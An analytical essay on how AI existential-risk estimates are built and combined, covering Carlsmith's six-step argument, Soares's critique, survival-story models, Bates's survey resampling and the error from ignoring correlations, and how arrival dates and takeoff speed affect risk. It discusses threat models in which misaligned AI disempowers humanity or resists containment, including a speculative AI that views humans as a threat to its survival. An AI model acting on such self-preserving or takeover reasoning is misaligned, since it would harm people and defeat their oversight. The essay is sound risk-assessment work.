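Kaufman defends the method by pointing out that businesses routinely estimate how many potential customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each stage, and do much better than if they guessed the overall rate. However, a business has watched thousands of people reach each stage, so it can count how many went on to the next without having to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the method works for steps nobody has ever observed.

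Step five of Carlsmith's argument is a good test of both sides. Carlsmith stated the condition properly. He considered a world in which misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, said that things would look dire there, and settled on a 40% chance that humans would lose power altogether. Yet he suspected that he hadn't updated enough on the condition. In his replies to Soares, he said he had been thinking about revising the number to reflect a greater correlation between worlds with that much damage and worlds where humans lose power altogether.

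A made-up example shows how much this might matter. Suppose society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. The chance of the trillion-dollar damage is 40% in a competent society and 90% in an incompetent one, which averages to Carlsmith's 65% for step four. The chance that the damage then grows into full disempowerment is 10% in the competent society and 70% in the incompetent one, which averages to his 40% for step five. But the damage is evidence of incompetence, so once it has happened, the probability that society is incompetent rises from 50% to 69%, and the probability for step five should be 52%. This would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.6%.

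One missed update therefore makes only a modest difference to the total, but several in a row matter more. Raising the probabilities of steps three, four and five by a quarter each, to 50%, 81% and 50%, would bring the total to 10%.

Soares's version of the complaint is that if people try to look reasonably uncertain by giving middling answers at every step, *n* steps will push the total towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from the multi-step format.

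Carlsmith's total didn't go up when he cut the argument to three steps, as it should have if the format largely determined the result. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he wrote the short version after getting used to the long one and deliberately tried to make the two consistent.

Soares's total instead fell from 77% to 69% when he went from three steps to six. Extra conditions can legitimately lower a total, but he was certain of both incentives and catastrophe, so the extra conditions should have made almost no difference. Part of the drop may be due to rounding, because he gave probabilities to the nearest 5%. If two steps have a combined probability of 95%, each should be about 97.5%, which he couldn't express at that precision.

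Other estimates show larger gaps between the product and the direct answer. One reviewer, who shared Yudkowsky's worry, gave six answers that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the six premises to a group of superforecasters, and in May 2023 their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but their median probability for all six being true was 1%. Some of that fivefold gap may come from correlation across the forecasters, since the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the products. A gap alone can't show which figure is better. Someone who distrusts long chains of premises will prefer the direct answer, but a person who answers directly may have forgotten how many things have to happen.

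Carlsmith made a similar point to Soares. Some claims need many separate things to be true, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Refusing to multiply the probabilities there would give a ridiculous answer. He thinks the skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and, if several steps have a common cause, making that cause a separate step.

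Carlsmith's candidates included a fast takeoff, general incompetence in civilisation, and Yudkowsky being "right about stuff in general". Carlsmith could see little connection in the world between how easy alignment is, when AI arrives and how well society responds. But if Yudkowsky was right about one of them, Carlsmith would trust him more about the others. This dependence within one person's beliefs could justify higher conditional probabilities even if no step made any later step more likely.

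### Whether survival is the long shot

Soares also thinks Carlsmith broke the wrong outcome into steps, because catastrophe may be the default, with survival depending on several things going right. Carlsmith's appendix includes a version about survival, but in it humanity survives if any one of the six steps to catastrophe fails to happen. If each step has a 50% chance, survival comes out at 63 in 64. This restates the original calculation, which would put catastrophe at 1 in 64.

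In Soares's example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the alignment problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research culture is competent about alignment (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares made the numbers up to show that someone can be just as modest at every step and end up with a 77.5% chance of disaster.

Carlsmith answered that humanity probably doesn't need all three. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Call the chance of survival when at least one condition is missing *s*. Then:

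P(survival) = 22.5% + 77.5% × *s*

Survival has a 30% chance if *s* is 10% and a 61% chance if *s* is 50%. The argument for catastrophe by default therefore depends mainly on *s* being small, and multiplying the three conditions gives no evidence about that. Soares's case for a small *s* has to come from his other claims, such as his low opinion of society's ability to respond.

The two lists are both consistent with any risk from 5% to 77.5%. Carlsmith says that his premises give a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six, so if his numbers are right, the risk is at least 5%. Soares's example, with the same allowance for other routes, gives a chance of survival of at least 22.5%, and so a risk of at most 77.5%. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much of the risk lies outside Carlsmith's six steps. Carlsmith told Soares that he didn't think the missing scenarios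 accounted for close to half of it. If so, counting them would less than double his total.

### Survival if any layer holds

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from the prospect of destruction and ask what might prevent it. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that this reverses the usual approach, which is to assume that humanity carries on and ask what might end it. Soares's example requires several things to go right, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne require only one of four layers to hold: a scientific barrier, a ban, alignment or oversight. They call these routes survival stories.

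Cappelen and his co-authors multiply conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith does, but the two totals aren't comparable because they cover different periods. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and his co-authors' model covers the next few thousand years. If APS systems first become feasible in 2090, that counts as avoiding catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument, while in the other model the danger begins then.

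Omissions also push the two estimates in opposite directions, since Carlsmith's total is too low if it leaves out routes to catastrophe, and the survival-stories total is too high if it leaves out routes to survival. The philosopher Leonard Dung made the second point. In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They argue that if you had listed the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, it would be odd if he stayed away for some other reason.

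Dung proposed adding a story in which many powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story. It resembles Aschenbrenner's hope and has the weakness Carlsmith identified, because it needs somebody to have built aligned systems. If the alignment route failed because nobody knew how to build them, this one fails too. It can help only where alignment partly worked, so it should get much less credit than an independent layer.

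Grossi makes the same objection to the original four stories. Cappelen and his co-authors say that the challenges facing each story are structurally independent. Grossi contrasts their layers with precautions against Covid, where washing your hands helped whether or not the government had closed the border. Oversight that relies on aligned AI lacks this independence, so Grossi put the risk above 6.25%, the product of four even chances.

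He thinks that a failed ban could damage alignment as well as oversight. An AI system that emerged despite a ban might learn from the historical record that humans had tried to prevent its existence, and conclude that they were a threat to it. This is speculative and depends on the system already caring about its own survival.

Grossi's last difficulty is how to account for survival routes that nobody has thought of. One option is to add a fifth layer called "other survival stories". If this layer has a 50% chance of failing once the first four have failed, the risk of destruction halves, from 6.25% to 3.1%. But if the layer contains four separate stories and each is given that same 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%, a sixteenth of the original figure. It falls that far even though nobody has learned how any of the four stories would work, or whether whatever made the first four layers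 fail would make these fail too.

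## Resampling survey answers with and without their correlations

Carlsmith had only a dozen reviewers, so one unusual person could change the averages a lot. Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, put similar steps to a larger group in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). He wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. Bates reported a 1.6% chance of catastrophe if AGI is invented. By his account, the fund's estimate was 15%, and it would have changed direction substantially if persuaded that the figure was 3%.

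### The survey

Bates recruited 42 people through the blog Astral Codex Ten and two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common topic. Fourteen described themselves as experts, some only marginally.

He adapted Carlsmith's steps to the contest. Respondents assumed that AGI would be invented, so he left out the feasibility step, and there was no 2070 deadline. Because the fund asked about AI that escapes human control, he added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task.

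| Step, given that AGI is invented and the earlier steps hold | All respondents | Self-described experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
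| The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts gave a much higher number for disempowerment but were close to everyone else on most of the other steps. Bates thinks this one step accounts for almost all of the difference between the two totals.

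### A method from the search for aliens

Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when reasonable-looking estimates suggest there should be many. Those estimates come from the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors, such as the number of planets per star that could support life. As Bates describes it, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of every factor, then repeatedly picked one at random for each and multiplied them. The results show how uncertain the research community is as a whole.

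Bates explains why this helps with an example from the writer Scott Alexander. In it, God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but seeing none wouldn't be surprising, because there was a 50% chance of that. Someone who looked only at the average would think there was a paradox.

The analogy with AI fails here because the Drake equation produces a number of civilisations, and the average number can be huge even if there are probably none. Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe produces a probability, and if we are unsure what that probability is, the average is the right estimate of the risk. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if God flipped a coin to decide whether the risk of extinction would be 3% or 33%, the risk before the flip would be 18%, the average of the two.

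Bates applied the method to his survey by picking one person's answer to the incentives question, another person's answer to the alignment question, and so on through the six steps, then multiplying them. He did this 5,000 times. About half the simulated results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.6%. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%, which he used as his headline figure.

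He argues that people underestimate how much one low number reduces the product. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and even a draw of 100% on the last step leaves the product there. This describes a typical simulated result well, but spread alone doesn't lower the arithmetic mean when the steps are independent.

### Why 18.7% became 1.6%

The discussion below Bates's essay shows that his two estimates, 18.7% and 1.6%, differ because he changed method partway through his table, not because the first ignores uncertainty and the second includes it, as he presents them. When a commenter asked whether the step averages in the table were geometric means, Bates confirmed that each was a geometric mean of odds and that he had then multiplied the six in the ordinary way. He admitted that changing method halfway down was "a tiny bit naughty", but said he wanted to show the resulting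 discrepancy.

The type of average matters because some respondents were nearly certain. Bates gives the example of three people who answer 50%, 99% and 99.99%. Their arithmetic mean is 83%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 99%.

Another commenter predicted that multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps would give the arithmetic mean of Bates's 5,000 simulated results. Bates tried it and got 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulation, and attributed the small difference to missing survey answers. The fall from 18.7% to 9.6% therefore comes from changing the type of average, and essentially none of it from adding uncertainty.

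The rest of the fall, from 9.6% to 1.6%, comes from changing back to geometric averaging of odds, which gives extra influence to numbers close to 0% or 100%. This method raised the averages for the individual steps, because most of those answers were high, but it lowered the average of the products, because most of them were low.

### Keeping each person's answers together

A third commenter suggested a test of whether it was safe to mix different people's answers. If answers to the six questions are unrelated, it shouldn't matter whether an analyst multiplies six answers from one person or one answer from each of six people. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean of the results rose to about 17.3%.

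| How the answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average each step, then multiply the averages | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then average | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The results for Carlsmith's reviewers were similar. Keeping each person's answers together more than doubled their mean. Bates's geometric mean rose much less than his arithmetic mean, as expected, because correlation affects the geometric mean only weakly.

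A made-up survey of three people shows why it matters to keep each person's answers together. The pessimist answers 90% to each of three questions, the moderate 50% and the optimist 10%. Multiplying each person's three answers gives 72.9%, 12.5% and 0.1%, which average 28.5%. If the analyst instead draws the answer to each question independently from the three people, there are 27 equally likely combinations, and their products average only 12.5%.

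After mixing, the pessimist's three 90% answers appear together in only one of the 27 combinations, compared with one of the three original sets. At least one of the optimist's 10% answers appears in 19 of the 27 combinations, up from one set in three, and a single 10% keeps the product at 8.1% or below.

Keeping each person's answers together also gives the pessimist more weight after each event that happens, as in the earlier two-person example. The weighted average answer rises from 50% on the first question to 71% on the second and 80% on the third, and their product is about 28.5%. Mixing answers across people keeps everyone's weight equal, so the average stays at 50% on every question.

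The correlations in a real survey can be much weaker than this and still make a large difference. Keeping each person's answers together multiplied Bates's mean by 1.8. With six steps, that increase only requires the weighted average at each of the last five to be about 12% higher than the unweighted one, for example 67% instead of 60%.

Bates also reported how many people gave probabilities below 10%, and these very low answers clearly tended to come from the same people. Five people gave exactly one, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four, for a total of 19 from ten people. If the 19 had been scattered at random among the 42 respondents, about 13 people would have given exactly one, and probably nobody would have given three or more.

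Mixing different respondents' answers spreads the low ones across more of the simulated results. Only 24% of the respondents gave any answer below 10%, but at least 37% of the simulated results would include one. Many of Bates's low-risk worlds therefore combine one person's very low answer with ordinary answers from five other people.

Skipped questions may explain some of the rise to 17.3%. Bates warned that because of them, the two methods wouldn't match perfectly even without correlation. If a spreadsheet multiplies only the answers a person gave, a skipped step counts as 100% and that person's total comes out too high. But skipped questions couldn't produce the bunching of low answers.

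The comparison also casts doubt on one of Bates's checks. He considered the respondents consistent because their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, close to the 18.7% he got by multiplying the step averages. However, the 23.2% is a geometric mean of odds, and averaging each person's own product the same way gives 2.3%. Some of that gap may arise because a product can fall far below 1%, while few people would give a number that small when asked directly. Even so, the respondents look much less consistent than the table suggests.

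### Bates's defence

Bates anticipated this problem, and his essay describes the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the best route to AGI turns out to be simulating a human brain in detail, alignment might be easy because the simulated brain would already have human values. An analyst who samples an answer about how AGI arrives therefore can't sample an answer about alignment independently. Bates had tried to fix this and thought a better statistician than him could do it.

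When a commenter pressed him, he called this the strongest argument against using the method for AI risk, but defended his conclusions in three ways.

He had calculated the correlations between the answers to each pair of questions and found more than chance would produce. More were positive than negative, but most involved the question about alignment. He didn't think they were strong enough to change the results much. However, when he kept each person's answers together in his own calculation, the combined effect was large. Pairwise correlations are a poor guide to that effect because small effects at several steps multiply.

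Bates next defended his general conclusion with a shorter version of the model. He merged steps that might not be separate, leaving four, because someone might think that an AGI with any real-world use will inevitably gain access to powerful resources, or that humanity's loss of power is bound to be a catastrophe. Very low-risk worlds became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. He took this as evidence that correlation between some steps doesn't undermine his conclusion.

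Merging two steps is only a partial test because it accounts for the correlation between those two, while Bates still drew the four remaining numbers independently. He also judged the result mainly by the geometric mean, which would have changed little even if correlation had mattered a great deal. The arithmetic mean would have been more informative.

Finally, he argued that the error was tolerable. He estimated that ignoring correlation might be lowering his result by about 50%, and said this was not a fatal problem when people are uncertain about the risk by a factor of ten. The contest's thresholds partly support him, since it treated a change to 7% or to 35% as major, and both 9.6% and 17.3% lie between those limits. But ignoring the correlation would change the direction of the advice for a fund that started at 15%, which would lower its estimate if it believed 9.6% and raise it slightly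 if it believed 17.3%.

The 1.6% is also sensitive to a few extreme answers to each question, a problem that has little to do with correlation. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question and ran the simulation again. The geometric mean rose to about 7%, which is more than four times his headline figure and closes about 40% of the gap between it and the fund's 15%.

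Bates cared more about the spread of results than about the headline figure. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, with a small chance of a very dangerous one, and that funders should spend more on finding out which. He thought the best question to investigate was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, because the answers differed most between his safe and dangerous simulations.

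The objection about correlation doesn't undermine that advice and may even strengthen it. In his simulations, learning that containment is hard doesn't change the probability that alignment is hard. If the two are correlated, the same discovery would change both estimates, so research on containment would be worth more than his model implies.

### What the correlation can stand for

The commenter who suggested the test also gave the best account of when mixing might be justified. Mixing seems to get more out of a small sample, since 42 people's answers to six questions can be combined in more than five billion ways, though all of these combinations draw on at most 252 answers. Mixing also removes the correlation, which helps if the correlation mainly reflects errors in people's reasoning and hurts if it reflects how the world works.

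Some of the correlation between answers may well be error, such as a habit of giving high numbers to every alarming question. Mixing different people's answers keeps that habit from compounding across the six steps. But a person may also give high numbers throughout because she thinks AI will become powerful quickly, which affects both alignment and containment. In that case, mixing would remove a real connection. Bates's data can't separate these explanations because he asked each person for one number per step and not for the reasoning behind it.

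Expertise explains little of the correlation. If the correlation came mainly from experts being more worried than everyone else, the two groups should have given very different answers to several questions, but they differed greatly only on disempowerment.

The 17.3% figure is therefore the better summary of what these 42 people believed, if we treat each person's answers as a set. It doesn't measure how the steps are linked in the world or show how any one person thinks they are linked.

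A commenter illustrated the last problem with two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. One thinks humanity's survival comes down to something like a fair coin toss. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. Only the second believes in separate safe and dangerous worlds, and only she would change her estimate greatly if she learned how hard alignment is. Bates's method treats the two answers identically. The spread in his results shows how much people disagree, but he interprets it as a spread of possible worlds.

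The survey also has more ordinary weaknesses, most of which Bates acknowledges. The respondents were volunteers from communities that worry about AI more than most people do. They understood "alignment" in different ways, and only some assumed that no other disaster would destroy humanity first. Several said that one number couldn't express their view, for example because they thought a very high or very low probability was more likely than anything in between. These differences in interpretation could create or hide correlations between the answers.

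Bates also checked briefly whether beliefs about timing were related to beliefs about risk. Seven respondents expected AGI after 2070 and three expected it in 2070. He found no significant difference between the answers of people who expected it before 2070 and those who expected it later, so he analysed everyone together. With so few people in the later group, he could have detected only a very large difference. Because he compared different people, he also couldn't learn whether any of them would have given a higher risk if told that AGI would arrive in ten years instead of fifty.

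## Timelines combined with risk that depends on the arrival date

A forecaster who thinks AGI would be more dangerous in ten years than in fifty can't express that view with one timeline and one risk figure. She needs an arrival-date-dependent risk, meaning a probability of catastrophe for each year in which advanced AI might arrive. She can then combine these risks with her timeline:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(AI arrives in year t) × P(catastrophe | AI arrives in year t)

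The Σ means that she calculates the product for every year and adds the results. Adding them is correct because advanced AI can arrive for the first time in only one year. The risk for each year includes a catastrophe at any later time, so if AI arrives in 2040 and destroys humanity in 2055, the catastrophe counts towards the risk for 2040.

Here is the calculation with invented numbers and with periods instead of single years.

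| AI arrives | Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 2031 to 2045 | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Later this century | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Not this century | 10% | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

Suppose a run of impressive new systems persuades her to change the arrival chances to 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, but not the three risks. The contributions become 18%, 3.75% and 0.5%, and the total rises to 22.25%. If she had used a fixed risk of 15% for every date, the same change would have raised her total only from 13.5% to 14.25%, because the chance that AI arrives at all went up by just five points. When the risk falls with later arrival, an earlier timeline also raises the total by moving probability from the safer years to the more dangerous ones.

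Her probability of catastrophe given that AI arrives this century also rises, from 16% ÷ 90% = 17.8% to 22.25% ÷ 95% = 23.4%, although she hasn't changed her mind about the danger in any particular year. Two people can therefore agree on every yearly risk and still disagree about how likely catastrophe is if AI arrives, because they expect different dates.

Using the risk at the median arrival date instead of computing the sum can give the wrong estimate. In the original example, the median falls between 2031 and 2045, so this shortcut gives 90% × 15% = 13.5%, which is too low. After the revision, the median falls in the earliest period, and the shortcut gives 95% × 30% = 28.5%, which is too high.

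The drop from 30% to 15% between the first two periods doesn't measure the effect of a delay, because some or all of it may arise from what the arrival date implies about other facts that affect the risk. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that she doesn't know whether scaling up today's methods is enough to produce advanced AI. The risk is 35% if it is and 10% if it isn't, whenever AI arrives. If AI came by 2030, she would be 80% sure that scaling was enough, and her risk would be 30%. If it came between 2031 and 2045, she would be only 20% sure, and her risk would be 15%. These answers match the table, but a treaty that held AI back from 2029 to 2035 wouldn't lower the risk, because a delay helps only if the extra time makes AI safer.

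### What the extra years might change

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. If ASI arrived later, there would be more years for alignment research and legislation, and probably more alignment researchers. Later AI models might also follow instructions better and behave more reliably in unfamiliar situations.

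The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, recommends a delay for similar reasons in its scenario *AI 2040* (2026). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development that allows time to solve alignment.

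An extra year before ASI arrives may reduce the risk more if it is gained when nearly superhuman systems already exist than if it is gained now. McAleese points out that much alignment research involves experiments on AI models, and that the results may be of little use if ASI turns out to work differently. As ASI gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. The same arrival date can therefore carry different risks, depending on when the extra years were gained.

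Waiting could also make ASI more dangerous. Hardware keeps getting cheaper, so a long delay could produce a hardware overhang, in which powerful hardware is abundant by the time someone works out how to build ASI. McAleese expects this to let many more organisations build it. They would find it harder to coordinate, some would be unable to afford safety teams, and inspectors would have more trouble spotting small laboratories than large ones. In his worst case, anyone could build ASI on a personal computer. However, the overhang depends on what caused the delay. If hardware progress also slowed, ASI could come later without becoming affordable to more people.

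A war between great powers before ASI arrives could destroy the cooperation that a safe transition needs, even if most people survived it. McAleese also considers that genetic engineering might produce much more intelligent researchers over the next several decades. They would speed up both AI and alignment, but he thinks alignment might gain more, because engineers could reach ASI by trial and error while alignment may require foresight and mathematical ability.

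Finally, while humanity waits, it could suffer some other disaster that an aligned ASI might have prevented. A full account therefore has to weigh the growing danger from other sources against the falling danger from AI.

### What one year of delay is worth

McAleese makes that comparison using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single dangerous transition, such as the creation of the first ASI. Delaying ASI gives state risks longer to build up, but it may make the transition safer.

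McAleese first estimates how likely a catastrophe would have been if somebody had created ASI in 2022. He thinks the risk would have been 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment. He also uses Toby Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk this century from *The Precipice*, which assumes serious efforts to reduce the risk. Some alignment work existed by 2022, though not much, so he chooses 50%. He then guesses that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, which would solve the problem in about 50 years.

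Next he adds up Ord's estimates for state risks. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century. Natural pandemics add about 1 in 10,000, and so do all other natural risks together. The total is about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times less than the one percentage point a year gained from alignment research. He says that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay ASI for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

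The best argument McAleese finds for developing ASI quickly is that, if it came first and was aligned, it could guide humanity through the dangers of other new technologies. If ASI came last, humanity would have to survive all of those dangers unaided and then face ASI as well. Ord's estimates of existential risk this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-caused risks and 1 in 50 for other human-caused risks. McAleese treats these as independent and gets a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

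McAleese concludes that acceleration might reduce total risk if these step risks are higher than AI risk or increasing. But by the test he proposes earlier in the paper, the value of one more year depends on how much each risk changes in that year, not on how close 8% is to 10%. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the reduction he expects from a year of alignment research. The dangers won't really be spread evenly, and the comparison would be very different in a year when somebody was about to release a lethal new technology. Still, his estimates support waiting much more strongly than his conclusion suggests.

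They favour it more strongly again once we notice that the risks overlap. A pandemic that destroys humanity before ASI arrives adds to the total only in those futures where humanity would have survived ASI. If *h* is the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe and *r* is the risk from ASI if it arrived now, a short delay reduces the total risk as long as:

*h* × (1 − *r*) < yearly fall in *r*

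With *r* at 50% and falling by one percentage point a year, delay is harmful only if the other dangers exceed 2% a year. If those dangers accumulate evenly at McAleese's rates, the total risk is 50% if ASI arrives in 2022, about 27% in 2047 and about 4% in 2072. After 2072, alignment is solved in this scenario, so waiting only adds danger.

These totals depend on the guess of one point a year. McAleese considers diminishing returns, a growing number of researchers and research that becomes more relevant over time, and guesses that together they make progress roughly linear. He adds that even if progress is uneven, its average rate will still be linear. But deciding whether to delay requires an estimate of the gain from the next year, which an average over 50 years doesn't provide. With diminishing returns, he says, the yearly gain would eventually fall below the yearly increase in other risks.

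McAleese's 50% and 10% are also hard to reconcile. The forecasts he collected mostly put a 50% chance on advanced AI by about 2040, when his line gives a risk of 32%. The line only falls to 10% in 2062. This may be partly because Ord's 10% allows for ASI not arriving this century, but McAleese assumes that it very probably will. So on his own assumptions, the AI risk he should be comparing with 8% is probably much higher than 10%.

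### A race between alignment and catastrophe

McAleese assigns a risk to each date directly. Bates instead built a model that calculates the risk from a contest between events, which he called a race to the end of humanity. He wrote it for an Open Philanthropy competition that asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070.

Bates compares Carlsmith's argument to a hurdles race with a single runner. Each premise is a hurdle, and if the runner clears them all, humanity is destroyed. Because there are no competitors, the runner's time doesn't matter. Bates adds competitors and considers how long each runner takes. One runner is out-of-control AI, another is a solution to alignment, and a third represents every other catastrophe, including a natural pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government and people deliberately using AI to kill or subjugate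 everyone. Whichever finishes first determines what happens to humanity.

For each of thousands of simulated races, Bates drew the dates at random from the answers to his 2022 survey. He kept the probability of clearing each hurdle fixed at its average so that any change in the result would come from the race and not from a new sampling method.

The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for alignment was 2060. If only the medians are compared, alignment always comes three to six years after catastrophe. But about 20% of the respondents put alignment before catastrophe, and alignment sometimes comes first when the dates vary from one comparison to the next.

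Adding the clock lowered Bates's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of about a third. (One sentence in his essay mistakenly calls this an increase of about 30%, but his figures and the rest of the essay describe a reduction.) Humanity's total risk fell by less, because quite a lot of the difference shifted to other disasters that happened first.

Bates also fixed the year of AI's invention in his model, and moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI. He calculates that a one-year delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, though he isn't confident that the model can support such a precise claim. McAleese's figure is ten times as large, partly because he starts with a risk of 50%, which leaves far more to remove. But at his rate, a 46-year delay would remove 92% of the starting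 risk, compared with about half in Bates's model.

The way Bates drew the dates may have made alignment more likely to arrive before catastrophe in his results. Suppose one respondent expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2045, while another expects catastrophe in 2070 and alignment in 2075. Neither thinks alignment will come in time. If an analyst draws the two dates separately, so that they can come from different people, as Bates did with the probabilities in his earlier essay, a quarter of the draws will pair catastrophe in 2070 with alignment in 2045. Alignment will then come first in those draws, though neither respondent predicted that.

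Another doubtful assumption is that alignment is solved all at once. In the model, the risk from out-of-control AI stays the same until the solution arrives and then drops to zero. Bates admits that this probably isn't how it would happen.

The assumption distorts the average less than one might expect. If the risk is 10% and a solution is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, then after 20 years there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is still 10%, for an average of 5%. The risk after 20 years would also be 5% if researchers instead removed it steadily over the 40 years.

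The results differ when no solution arrives, or when the one that arrives is incomplete. Bates treated people who gave no date for alignment as believing it impossible, so extra time did not help alignment in their worlds. If a solution arrives in time in 30% of worlds and removes all the risk there, a 10% risk falls to 7%. If partial progress also removed a quarter of the risk in the other 70%, the total would be 5.25%. If the solution instead removed only three-quarters of the risk where it arrived, and nothing helped elsewhere, the total would be 7.75%. Partial progress could even increase the risk by making a misaligned system look good enough to deploy, which is the danger in Carlsmith's third step.

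Bates tried one variation in which humanity is also saved if researchers invent a reliable test for misalignment before anyone exposes AI to situations where it could gain great power. This moved substantial probability from catastrophe to alignment, and he guesses that a plausible model with several steps might halve the risk again. He presents the result cautiously because he isn't an alignment expert. His model also assumes that time is what limits alignment, though the limit may be money or expertise, and it omits the possibility that governments respond by funding more research.

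Only one respondent expected alignment to be solved before AI is invented. On nearly everyone else's forecast, it would have to be solved between invention and catastrophe, and a fast takeoff would shorten that period. If early AI also tends to bring a fast takeoff, people may have the least time to react when they have prepared the least.

### One simulation for timelines and takeoff

An analyst can represent that link by simulating the arrival date and the takeoff together. Tom Davidson built an early model of this sort, which Open Philanthropy published. It uses effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with the quality of its algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His model's median time for that increase was three years.

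A simplified version shows how the two become linked. Suppose the 20% level needs a million times today's effective compute, and full automation needs 10,000 times more than that. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the first increase takes six years and the second takes four. If it grows a hundredfold every year, they take three years and two years. An analyst who is unsure of the growth rate and tries many values will find that early arrival and fast takeoff occur in the same runs, even though she hasn't assumed any direct effect of one on the other.

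The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this in much more detail. It starts with time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. The model extends the trend to predict when AI could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. It then follows improvements in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until AI surpasses the best human researchers. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help. Each run uses different values for the uncertain inputs and produces an arrival date and a takeoff.

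One way to measure how explosive a model run becomes is to compare how long AI takes to double its contribution to the speed of research with how long it takes to double it again, assuming no extra computing power and no further improvement in coding. If every doubling takes 70% as long as the one before and the first takes six months, the next takes about four, and an unlimited number would fit into 20 months. Real limits on intelligence would eventually stop this. In the model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

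With Eli Lifland's inputs, 17% of all the project's runs accelerated more sharply than the 70% rate from its earlier *AI 2027* forecast. Among runs that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% did. (A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the work of a company's whole coding staff if every member were as good as the best, worked 30 times as fast and were copied 30 times.) The measure leaves out growth in computing power, which speeds up the simulated takeoffs, so these percentages aren't the chances of reaching superintelligence within a particular time.

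The project gives two reasons for the link. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so they bring the date forward and speed up what follows. The modellers also specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. The link therefore comes partly from the model's structure and partly from the modellers' beliefs. Running more simulations would measure the link more precisely but wouldn't test whether it holds. Kokotajlo, who helped to build the model, isn't sure that shorter timelines mean faster takeoff.

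Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% in runs with this sharp acceleration and 10% in the rest. The average risk is then 15% across all runs, but 20.5% in those where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The risk depends on the arrival date even without assuming that an extra year of alignment research helps.

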